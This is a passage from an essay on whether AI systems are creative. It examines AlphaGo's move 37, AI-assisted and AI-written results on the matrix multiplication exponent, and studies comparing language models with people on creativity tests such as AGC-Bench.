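where q is the move's average result so far (from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win), p is the probability from the policy network, n is how often the search has tried the move, m is the total number of simulations from that position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that a human would be likely to play, but it shrinks as the search tries them. Over time, results count for more and human habits for less. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

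An invented example shows how this can outweigh a very low probability. Suppose there are only two moves, an ordinary one with p = 0.9999 and an average result of 0.1, and an odd one with p = 0.0001 and an average result of 0.2. Let c be 5, and let q be 0 for a move that the search has not tried. After 10,000 simulations, all of the ordinary move, the ordinary move scores 0.15 and the odd one 0.05. The scores become equal at about 58,000 simulations, and the search tries the odd move for the first time. Its score jumps to about 0.26, and the search keeps choosing it. By about 117,000 simulations it has become the most frequently tried move, so AlphaGo would play it. If the search had stopped at 50,000 simulations, it would never have tried the odd move.

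Kat Bailey's blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* raises this possibility for the real move. Bailey also argues that the move's high rating must have come from the value network, since the fast program that finishes the games had learned from human positions. This is likely but not certain, because a player who would never think of a move may still win from the position it leads to. The finished games could therefore have favoured move 37 as well.

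### One in 10,000

The famous estimate that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37 comes from DeepMind. Google published it in a post after the match, saying it was "based on our data", and Fan Hui, in the Google Arts & Culture exhibition, attributes it to AlphaGo's own calculations. It is therefore a model's prediction rather than a count of how often professionals had declined to play such a move. The 2015 version of the model had learned from games on a public server, so it may not precisely predict what the best professionals would do.

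A low probability also doesn't show that a move is good, since most moves that no human would play are bad. Humans play improbable moves too, and Google gives the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. AlphaGo made a mistake on its next move, possibly because its search had not explored such an improbable reply enough.

### Rules, technique and value

In Wiggins' terms, the simplest analysis treats each possible move in a position as a concept. R is then the rules of Go, E is winning, and T is the way a player looks for moves. Move 37 was legal, so it belonged to the conceptual space. Both players had the same aim but differed in T. A typical professional would have rejected the fifth-line move immediately, whereas AlphaGo's search could return to it after giving it a very low initial probability. This makes the move an example of exploratory creativity.

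AlphaGo did not change its T during the game either. A post in the Go forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* cites a developer as saying that the same version played the entire match. Any T-transformation had happened in training, when self-play gave the program a standard for judging positions that did not depend on human opinion.

### Does convention belong to R?

This analysis leaves out what made the move shocking. Fan Hui says that the move "goes against all conventional teaching", and Wiggins meant R to represent roughly a community's shared understanding of what is acceptable. Go conventions can be very strong. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024. Eight ways of playing the first two moves account for 90 per cent of them, although nothing in the rules requires this. In 1996 the great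 player Go Seigen criticised an eighth move that had been growing in popularity and had a respectable record, and the move soon vanished from professional play.

If convention is part of R, move 37 was a valued example of what Wiggins calls an aberration. His remedy is to expand R to include it, and professionals soon began to do something similar. After the fourth game, the commentator Song Taegon said that people were rethinking moves they had considered bad. A year later, the world champion Zhou Ruiyang said that "no move is impossible to play anymore" in a collection of comments published by Google DeepMind (2017).

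Still, conventions differ from rules, as an example from Beheim's history shows. In the earliest Chinese games in the collection, the rules fixed the positions of the first four stones. Japanese players had abandoned this rule, which allowed games that had been impossible under it. That was an R-transformation on any reading. But someone who played the move that Go Seigen condemned was still playing Go. Conventions about good play are mostly predictions about which moves win, and a move that breaks one and wins shows that the prediction was wrong, at least in that position. Putting such predictions into R would also blur the line between R and E, which Wiggins wanted to keep separate.

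For these reasons, convention in Go fits better in T, as a technique that many players share. This requires a small change to the framework, because Wiggins treats T as belonging to one creator. Those who prefer to put convention in R can reasonably say that Go was transformed, but they should credit the players. AlphaGo had learned convention only as probabilities, so it had no rule against fifth-line shoulder hits to revise. Its victory would not have changed how humans play Go if professionals had dismissed the move as a fluke.

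### What professionals did next

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For quality, they had KataGo choose its own best move in every position and compared the chances of winning:

quality = 100% − (win rate of KataGo's move − win rate of the human's move)

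Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the collection. A game that first departs from the earlier games at move 10 scores 50, and one that does so at move 20 scores 40.

The quality of players' moves had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, and then it rose sharply. Novelty rose too, even though the growing stock of recorded games makes it harder to play something new early in a game. Before 2016, the move that departed from recorded games was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and the new ones by 1.11, so the gap almost closed, though new moves were still not better on average.

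To test whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Players also improved between moves 21 and 50, where positions are nearly always new, and in their replies to opponents who had departed from KataGo's choices. Adding 600,000 computer-generated moves to the earlier record barely altered the rise in novelty. These checks rule out simple copying as the whole explanation, but they would not detect a player who had memorised KataGo's second choice or another program's first choice.

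The improvement probably came more from practising with Go programs than from watching AlphaGo. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, review a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of moves stayed fairly stable until a free program became available in early 2017. They also describe a natural experiment in which South Korean players without access to such a program during army service did not improve significantly, while their peers did. Lee said in an anniversary lecture that the programs had widened the gap between the top players and the rest because the top players use them better, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026).

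Beheim's data, which cover a longer period, suggest that AlphaGo's effect on openings was modest. The mix of first and second moves shifted abruptly in 2018, but the yearly rate of change has since returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. No new families of openings appeared, whereas young Japanese professionals had introduced many in the early 1930s. This is compatible with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because a game can begin with two familiar moves and first differ from all earlier recorded games at the eighth. Programs that learned without any human games also arrived at many of the openings people already used, so the conventions AlphaGo overturned were a small part of a mostly sound tradition.

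### Was the move creative?

Lee had assumed that AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but Dean quotes him as saying after move 37, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Fan Hui called the move a moment of inspiration. Hassabis argued in the exhibition that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, and that a move is creative only if it also works. Move 37 meets this standard, which is close to the psychologists' definition.

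Move 37 stood out because it was a kind of move that strong players had learned not to consider. The 37th move of almost any professional game is new in the literal sense, since by Shin and colleagues' count, 99 per cent of games have departed from every recorded sequence by move 21.

On the other side, Dean, who teaches machine learning at Cornell, wrote in November 2026 that she basically agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". Her students already knew most of the parts she used in her lecture on it. But a simple method can find something nobody expected, and AlphaGo's was far from brute force. Against Fan Hui, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov. The simplicity matters more if creativity depends on what the creator intends or understands, which the result of a game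 cannot show.

Google's 2016 post calls AlphaGo "really a human achievement". DeepMind's engineers deserve credit for the method, but none of them chose move 37, and it surprised the professionals who knew the game best. Their share of the credit for the move is therefore more like a teacher's share in a student's work.

In his anniversary essay of March 2026, Hassabis still calls move 37 creative, but he now sets a higher standard for true invention, which would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go. A system that did this would have to choose R and E for itself, whereas AlphaGo's designers supplied both. This is a limit on what AlphaGo did, but it applies equally to Lee's move 78 and to every brilliant move by a professional who never invented a game.

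## Faster matrix multiplication: from search programs to a proof

AlphaGo could choose only its moves, but in the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, people have gradually let programs make more of the choices. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor filled in tables of coefficients whose form its designers had chosen. In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved exactly how fast any method can become. A computer can check all these results, so the disagreements are about their originality.

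### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To find the entry in row i and column j of the product of A and B, one multiplies the numbers in row i of A by the corresponding numbers in column j of B and adds the results. If A and B are two-by-two and C is their product, for example, then c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the school method takes eight.

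In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven:

- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The four entries of the product are c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ and c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. In c₁₂, for instance, the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

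The method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it gains nothing on a single pair of two-by-two matrices. But the entries can themselves be matrices, and multiplying large matrices takes far more work than adding them. A fast method for small matrices therefore gives a fast method for large ones, as Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT explains in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024). A four-by-four matrix is a two-by-two arrangement of two-by-two blocks, so using Strassen's trick twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, using it ten times takes about 282 million multiplications, compared with 1.07 billion for the school method.

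Strassen's method multiplies two n × n matrices, where n = 2ᵏ, using 7ᵏ multiplications, which is n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest such power that any method can approach. Doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by 8 with an exponent of 3, by 7 with Strassen's exponent, and would multiply it by 4 with an exponent of 2. The exponent ignores constant factors, so a method with a lower exponent may still be slower on every matrix that would fit in a computer.

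The exponent cannot be below 2, because an algorithm must write down all n² entries of the answer. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, though Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions on this were based on a sense of how the world should be. By 2025 the best proven upper bound was 2.371339.

### Programs that search for small cases

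AlphaTensor turned the search for methods like Strassen's into a game for one player. Each product in such a method has three lists of coefficients: u for combining the entries of A, v for combining the entries of B, and w for adding the result to the entries of the answer. For four-by-four matrices, each list has 16 coefficients. The task itself is a three-dimensional array, T, of 16 × 16 × 16 numbers, recording which entries have to meet and where their product belongs. A list of r products is a correct method if

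T = u₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ w₁ + … + uᵣ ⊗ vᵣ ⊗ wᵣ

where u ⊗ v ⊗ w is the array whose entry at position (i, j, k) is uᵢvⱼwₖ. The player starts with T and subtracts one array of this form on each move. Getting to all zeros in r moves gives a method with r multiplications, and the subtraction itself proves that the method works.

In ordinary arithmetic, the coefficients were whole numbers from −2 to 2, which allowed 5⁴⁸ combinations (about 3.6 × 10³³) for each move, compared with about 250 possible moves in Go. Like AlphaGo, AlphaTensor searched for good moves with a neural network and tree search. Each move subtracted a point, so shorter games scored higher, and the network learned from the games it had played.

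AlphaTensor's best-known result was a method for multiplying four-by-four matrices with 47 multiplications. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For five-by-five matrices in the same arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the record from 98 multiplications to 96. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer published a reply in which they transformed AlphaTensor's method into one with 95. The MetaFilter post *AI Has Not Put Human Mathematicians Out of Work Yet* (2022) called their reply "understatedly snarky".

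DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for programs instead of moves. It needs a working program to start from and an automatic test that gives any program a score. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some of the better programs found so far.
2. It shows them to a language model, which proposes changes to the code.
3. It runs the changed program and scores it.
4. It stores the good ones for later rounds.

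For matrix multiplication, the starting program took random coefficients and gradually adjusted them to reduce the error. A program's score depended on the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number from different random starts. Rounding the coefficients then gave an exact method, which a computer could check.

One of the evolved programs found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. DeepMind presented this as the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that setting in 56 years. The saving is small, but it compounds when the method is applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. For matrices with 1,024 rows, it reduces 282 million multiplications to 255 million, and the exponent falls from 2.807 to 2.792.

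Methods with 48 multiplications had existed since 1968, but of a different kind. Shmuel Winograd had used the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The term a₁a₂ depends only on a row of A and b₁b₂ only on a column of B, so each can be reused in four entries of the answer. For four-by-four matrices this takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications, and Abraham Waksman reduced the number to 46 in 1970. But the identity requires b₂a₂ to equal a₂b₂, which holds for numbers but not generally for matrices. Winograd's and Waksman's methods therefore fail when the entries are blocks (smaller matrices), so they cannot be applied recursively as Strassen's can. AlphaEvolve's method does not require the entries to commute.

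Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic showed that the method didn't need complex coefficients by converting it into one that uses only rational coefficients. This made the saving available for real matrices. With complex coefficients, the method can require multiplying complex numbers even when the matrices are real, and each of those multiplications takes at least three real ones.

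None of this affected the record for the exponent, which came from much more abstract methods. AlphaEvolve also contributed to that work, in an August 2026 paper that lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, places this result in a line of work that began with Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd's bound of 2.3755 and had changed only the third decimal place in more than thirty years.

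### The faster method of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematical manuscripts, written mainly by an internal model. Three of them lowered the exponent, the first slightly, the second to below 2.258 for complex numbers, and the third to 9/4, or 2.25. With an exponent of 2.25, doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by about 4.76.

The third proof starts from a way of multiplying polynomials that takes surprisingly few multiplications. The product of two polynomials with p coefficients each has 2p − 1 coefficients. The school method takes p² multiplications, but one can also evaluate both polynomials at 2p − 1 points, multiply the pairs of values and work out the product from the results. This takes only 2p − 1 multiplications, not counting those by fixed constants. The aim is then to use these polynomial products to compute matrix products.

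The amount of work in a matrix product is its volume, the number of multiplications in the school method. Let ν(p, q) be the volume one can extract, on average over a very large batch, from multiplying a polynomial with p coefficients by one with q. Li's streamlined version of the proof relies on four facts:

- ν(p, 1) = p, since multiplying p numbers by a single number is already a small matrix product.
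- ν(p, q) = ν(q, p).
- ν(p, q) ≥ ½[ν(p, q − 1) + ν(p, q + 1)]. One can exchange two equal polynomial products for a slightly shorter one and a slightly longer one.
- ν(p, 3q + p − 1) ≥ 3ν(p, q). One can exchange a long product for three short ones.

The last exchange starts with the lowest q and the highest q coefficients of the long polynomial. Their products with the other polynomial do not overlap and leave a gap of q positions. The proof uses the middle coefficients to fit a third product into this gap.

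By the third fact, each extra coefficient adds no more volume than the one before. Going from q to 3q + p − 1 takes 2q + p − 1 steps and, by the fourth fact, adds at least 2ν(p, q). The first step is the largest, so it must add at least 2ν(p, q)/(2q + p − 1). When q is close to p, this is a proportional increase of about 2/(3p). Lengthening both polynomials by one coefficient gives about twice that, 4/(3p), and a quantity growing at this rate grows like p^(4/3).

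So 2p − 1 multiplications are enough for a matrix product of volume p^(4/3). A square matrix product of volume V has V^(1/3) rows and takes about V^(ω/3) multiplications, which gives

p^(4ω/9) ≤ 2p − 1

For very large p this can hold only if 4ω/9 is at most 1, and so ω ≤ 9/4.

### Untangling shared numbers

The third and fourth facts are the difficult ones to justify, because the products that come out of an exchange share some of their numbers. These shared numbers label rows in one product and columns in another. If they always played the same role, the products would fit together into one large matrix product. Coppersmith and Winograd described this conflict in 1990, and Li sees much of the later work as an effort to limit its effects.

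OpenAI's manuscripts remove the conflict altogether with what Li calls the untwisting lemma. According to the lemma, many products that have the same shape and share one set of numbers are worth as much, in a large enough batch, as if the shared numbers had always played the same role. The proof adds a polynomial multiplication as a catalyst, which separates the products so that each can be relabelled independently. The catalyst is available again afterwards, so the extra computation per product becomes negligible over a large batch.

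The original proof established the exponent without constructing the method. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, supplied an explicit one, in which c polynomial multiplications do the work of c + 2. The price is one extra coefficient in each of the polynomials on one side. For a given c, the exponent can come as close as one likes to

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

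With c = 10 this is about 2.367, which is lower than the August record. With c = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. Pass calls the method "galactic" because its constant factors are so large that nobody will use it in practice.

### Why no method can do better

Proving a lower bound means ruling out every possible method, rather than finding one good method as for an upper bound. Earlier lower bounds had not shown that the exponent ω is greater than 2. Markus Bläser, for example, had shown that about 2.5n² multiplications are necessary. On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that ω cannot be below 9/4, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

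*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument, a proof by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could be used to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly. These networks test whether all the words in a list are different, and each node handles at most three bits. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for such networks, even when they test many lists at once and share work between the lists. Repeated compression would eventually take them below this minimum, so the faster method cannot exist.

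The number 9/4 comes from geometry. The proof assigns arrays like AlphaTensor's T a value that behaves like a distance. In matrix multiplication, the three shared indices form a triangle, and the critical case is a tripod with three equal arms, which produces the ratio 9/4.

The proof also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, no matter how many additions are allowed. This bound is weak for small matrices. For two-by-two matrices it gives 3, although the true minimum is 7, and it exceeds Bläser's bound only when n is above about 600. It matters because it grows faster than any multiple of n².

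The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had never trusted his colleagues' confidence that ω was 2, but he had no strong argument against it. He was shocked that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2 at all. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had not expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

### What people and proof checkers have confirmed

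Researchers re-proved the October result within weeks. Besides Pass's constructive proof, Shpilka (2026) gave another explicit method in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. OpenAI had stated the result for complex numbers. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) extended it to every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). They also proved that no combination of the same ingredients could give an exponent below 9/4. The November proof then ruled out getting below 9/4 with other ingredients.

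Both results also have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's formal proof of the upper bound is about 20,700 lines long. Aristotle, another AI system, formalised Pass's version in about 3,600 lines in a single run.

The Lean theorem for the November result covers methods built from addition, subtraction and multiplication, and counts each operation as one unit. It establishes that the exponent is 9/4 over every field. The manuscript also allows division and gives the bound for each n. Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions does not change the exponent over infinite fields, so the difference matters little for the main question. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that the website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof in December and ran it through two separate checking programs, which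 both accepted it.

### How much people fixed in advance

| Stage | Form of the answer | Score | Method of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | A list of products for one size of matrix, with coefficients from a small set | Number of products | Tree search guided by a network that learns |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | A list of products for one size of matrix, with a wider choice of coefficients | Fewest products reached, and how often | A program that a language model rewrites |
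| OpenAI, October 2026 | A proof that some exponent is achievable | The exponent, if the proof is correct | Left to the model |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | A proof about every possible method | Whether the proof is correct | Left to the model |

In Wiggins' terms, AlphaTensor had a fixed space (R) and a fixed standard of value (E), and it improved its technique (T) only by training the network. AlphaEvolve kept much the same R and E but searched among techniques, since each candidate was itself a search program. This is close to the higher-level search in Wiggins' framework, although people still supplied the test for comparing techniques.

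The score matters as much as the freedom. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve could improve their methods gradually because a method with 50 products is correct and scores only slightly worse than one with 49. A proof with a gap has no such score, and the gap may take one line or ten years to fill. The model that wrote OpenAI's proofs therefore had to judge for itself which unfinished ideas were promising. Colton and Wiggins list this kind of judgement among the responsibilities of a creative system. The published accounts contain little about how the model did it.

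People still chose the questions and which results to publish. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026) that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 research problems. By late November the collection held 730 manuscripts in 375 series, and each selected result had taken an average of about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro. If each series answers one problem, OpenAI published results on fewer than a tenth of the problems. This selection deserves less of the credit than it would with poems, because a proof checker can do much of it without any taste, though only about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof.

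### New ideas or old ones recombined?

Li gives the most detailed account of where the October proof came from, and finds both a new idea and established techniques. Li considers the untwisting lemma "the main conceptual breakthrough" and more important than the bound itself. But the lemma's proof is an uneven application of the laser method, which Strassen introduced in 1987. The catalyst is an ordinary polynomial multiplication, and cancelling it afterwards is a standard step. Li describes the final value of 9/4 as the result of a careful search for objects to which the lemma applies. The manuscripts also credited earlier work poorly, which was one of Li's reasons for writing.

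While studying the laser method in the spring of 2026, Li had arrived at a conjecture equivalent to the lemma, tested it on the known examples and come to believe it. Several attempts at a proof failed, as did computer experiments and consultations with the AI models of the time. So at least one human expert had thought the lemma might be true before OpenAI's model found a way to prove it.

The step was significant, even though its ingredients were old. Applying the lemma to the array that Strassen studied in 1987 lowers his bound from 2.479 to 2.322 without any new objects, and that is better than any bound researchers achieved in the following 39 years. The lemma is also more than a lucky fit to the problem it was made for, because it settles a separate question from 2013. Henry Cohn and Christopher Umans had defined a looser version of the exponent, in which a method may multiply each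 term by any non-zero factor, and Li shows in a few lines that this version equals ω.

Most claims about transformation depend on where someone later draws the boundary of the old space, but here mathematicians had already drawn one. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a broad family of laser methods, applied to Coppersmith and Winograd's arrays, could never bring the bound on the exponent below 2.3078. OpenAI's second manuscript brought it below 2.258 using mainly one of the same arrays, which was possible because the catalyst takes the argument outside the methods that the 2015 theorem covers.

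If that family of methods is the conceptual space, the proof lies outside it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents built on language models cannot transform a domain. If the space is all valid mathematics, the model only explored it, as every mathematician does. Li points out that the argument also stays within a broader class of methods that researchers had described in 2018. The belief that ω was 2, like the Go players' distrust of the fifth line, was a mistaken prediction rather than a rule.

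Nobody has yet published a comparable analysis of the November proof. Maier describes it as long, new and dependent on companion manuscripts released the same day, and Aaronson expects that results of this kind may take years to understand. A proof checker can establish that every step follows, but not which steps are new. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but doesn't doubt that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in them could do all sorts of new things.

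## Language models and people compared at producing ideas

No program can settle whether a new use for a brick is a good one, in the way that a proof checker can settle whether a theorem is correct. Comparisons of language models with people therefore rely on ratings, or on formulas that stand in for ratings. They also have to distinguish the novelty of a single idea from the variety of a set of ideas. If a hundred people ask the same chatbot for an unusual use for a brick, they may all receive the same idea, even if it is new to each of them.

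### How psychologists score ideas

The usual test of divergent thinking is the Alternative Uses Test, which was also given to Olteţeanu's program OROC. Traditional scoring measures the number of answers (fluency), the number of different kinds of answer (flexibility), how unusual the answers are (originality) and how detailed they are (elaboration).

One of the highest-scoring human participants in *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) suggested using a brick as a rustic paperweight, a "boho door stop", a visual aid for a class about keeping devices up to date, and a visual aid for explaining to one's parents why they can't activate an old phone. The last two are jokes based on people calling a dead phone a brick.

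The fluency score is four. The flexibility score might be two, because the first two answers use the brick as a weight and the others are puns on the word. For originality, suppose 40 people in a sample of 200 suggest a paperweight, 50 suggest a door stop and nobody else thinks of the phones. A scorer who gives a point for any answer from fewer than 5 per cent of the sample would award two points. A scorer who didn't know the slang might reject both phone answers as irrelevant.

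Software can replace the scorer by measuring how far apart words are in meaning. The Divergent Association Task relies on this entirely. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and the standard version scores the first seven valid ones:

score = 100 × average of (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)) over all 21 pairs

Here wᵢ and wⱼ are vectors that represent the meanings of two words. If the average cosine is 0.2, for example, the score is 80. People averaged 76.95 in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, a 2024 comparison with GPT-4.

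### Why a model's score may mean less

Psychologists reuse the same few objects in alternative uses tests, and their articles describe the tests, the scoring and many of the answers. All of this may be in a language model's training data. If the model repeats a use for a brick that a participant thought of years ago, the answer may score well, but in Boden's terms it is not even P-creative, because it is not new to the model. A person could also have heard the answer before, but few people have read the research on the test they are taking.

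The Divergent Association Task avoids stock answers, but words picked at random can score well on it. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) compared models with a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary, and no family of models beat the program at any setting. They used newer word vectors than the standard test does, because the standard ones tend to reward rare words. When they named the test and asked the models for words that would maximise the score, most families scored higher than they had with the normal instructions, so the models evidently had some information about what the test rewards.

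The test can still be useful for people, because those who do well on it also tend to do well on other tests of creativity, and people don't answer by sampling a dictionary. But the score is only indirect evidence of creativity, and the connection may not hold for a program that can produce unrelated words by other means.

Nakajima and colleagues' alternative gives the model a cue and asks for words that are related to it but different from one another. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave "fragmentation", "coalition" and "inclusion", among others. Small, fast models generally produced more varied words, while larger ones stayed closer to the cue. The new test is an improvement, but its relevance requirement is lenient. A model passes if its words are, on average, more closely related to the cues than random words are. Every model passed, so the final ranking still depends only on how different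 the words were from one another.

Larger models seem to do better on the original task, but the gains shrink as size increases. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gave the task 700 times to each of 35 models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters and included versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

### AGC-Bench

Beaty and colleagues combined many creativity tests, because a single test with a known weakness is a poor basis for comparing models. They screened 3,101 papers, identified 497 creativity benchmarks and converted 78 of them to a common format. Their main results use the 67 text-based benchmarks, which cover brainstorming, problem solving (including MacGyver problems), science, stories, figurative language and humour.

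The study tested 83 models released between 2024 and 2026, normally with reasoning switched off, on up to 50 items from each dataset. A model's overall score is the average number of standard deviations it fell above or below the mean of all the models. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 0.80, followed by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with 0.74 each. The order varied by domain. Kimi K2.5, tenth overall, led in problem solving, and a fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 led in figurative language. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

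On 24 of the datasets, other language models did the scoring. Two of three judges (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-4.1 mini) rated each answer, and Beaty and colleagues then corrected for differences in strictness. Their statistical model gives the probability that judge r awards an answer more than k points:

P(rating ≥ k + 1) = σ(αᵣ(θ − βᵣₖ))

Here θ is the quality of the answer, αᵣ measures how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones, and βᵣₖ is the quality an answer needs to get that rating from the judge. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability. GPT-4.1 mini was the most lenient judge, with a typical β of −0.90, compared with 0.04 for Gemini. With α at 1, an average answer (θ = 0) would reach a given rating 71 per cent of the time with GPT-4.1 mini and 49 per cent of the time with Gemini. Fitting the model to all the ratings gives an estimate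 of θ that accounts for these differences between judges.

The correction removes differences between judges, but it cannot detect a taste that all three share. Beaty and colleagues' own checks suggest that this matters. They trained a new judge on the corrected ratings and tried it on 718 short stories that people had already rated from 1 to 5:

| Writer of the stories | Human raters | Earlier GPT judge | New judge |
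|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.93 | 3.09 | 2.47 |
| GPT-3 | 2.85 | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| GPT-4 | 2.94 | 3.92 | 2.98 |

Human raters found stories by people and by GPT-4 equally creative. The earlier judge scored GPT-4's stories 0.83 points higher than people's, and the new judge scored them 0.51 points higher. This kind of bias matters less when comparing models with each other than when comparing them with people.

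### One factor, but of what?

Models that did well in one domain usually did well in the others. Beaty and colleagues measured this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for the correlations among many scores. They applied it to 83 models, each with one score in each of six domains. The largest factor accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance, compared with the roughly one sixth expected if the six scores had been unrelated. Beaty and colleagues call this factor C, by analogy with g, the general factor in human intelligence.

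C might be a general creative ability, or it might only reflect that some models are better at everything. Among children aged four to twelve, shoe size, vocabulary and running speed would also produce a strong common factor, because all three increase with age. Differences in size and training among the 83 models could likewise raise all of a model's scores together. AGC-Bench scores correlate at 0.77 with a widely used index of models' general intelligence.

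Beaty and colleagues reply that C is related to general ability but separable from it. They gave the models letter puzzles with scrambled alphabets, which require a model to work out a rule rather than rely on familiar patterns. After they removed the variance that the puzzle results predicted, one factor accounted for 76.8 per cent of what remained. They prefer the puzzles to the intelligence index because the index mixes reasoning with knowledge. They also found that AGC-Bench scores helped predict how closely a model's ratings of creative work agreed with people's, beyond what tests of reasoning and knowledge predicted.

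The reply shows that C is more than skill at letter puzzles, but not that it is specific to creativity. The puzzle results share only about 28 per cent of their variance with the creativity scores, so controlling for them does not remove most of the differences in what models know, how well they write and how well they follow instructions. Comparing models with the same score on the broader index would be a harder test. If the models that wrote better jokes still invented better metaphors, that would be much stronger evidence of a general creative ability.

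The ranking also seems to depend on the measure. Beaty and colleagues gave 80 of the models another five tasks, and the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.56 with the first. Ministral 8B rose from 69th to third, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last. An earlier study that they cite, with 17 models and nine tasks, found that scores were more closely related within domains than across them. C probably measures mostly general quality, perhaps with some creative ability.

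### "Be creative"

Beaty and colleagues offer another kind of evidence that they are measuring creativity. On the five extra tasks, they told 18 models either to "be creative" or to "be effective". Models scored higher when told to be creative, and the average gain was 1.40 times the standard deviation of the gains across models. Turning on reasoning in ten models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-5.1, produced an average gain of only 0.34 on the same measure. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 92 per cent of models would improve with the instruction and 63 per cent with reasoning.

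The comparison favours the instruction to "be creative". On these five tasks, software scores on-topic answers for novelty and diversity, which is roughly what that instruction requests. It doesn't measure what "be effective" requests. The effect of reasoning was measured against an ordinary prompt, in a different group of models. The result shows that models can produce more unusual answers on request, but not that reasoning contributes little to creative work that has to succeed, such as finding a proof.

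### The best people and the best models

A group of 201 people did the same five tasks as the models: alternative uses, scientific ideas, design problems, metaphors and short stories. The best person scored 0.65 and the best model, Kimi K2, scored 0.53, so Beaty and colleagues conclude that the top human still leads. Similarly, CORDIS's *Is AI more creative than us* reports that the most creative tenth of people beat every model tested on the Divergent Association Task, though GPT-4 beat the average person.

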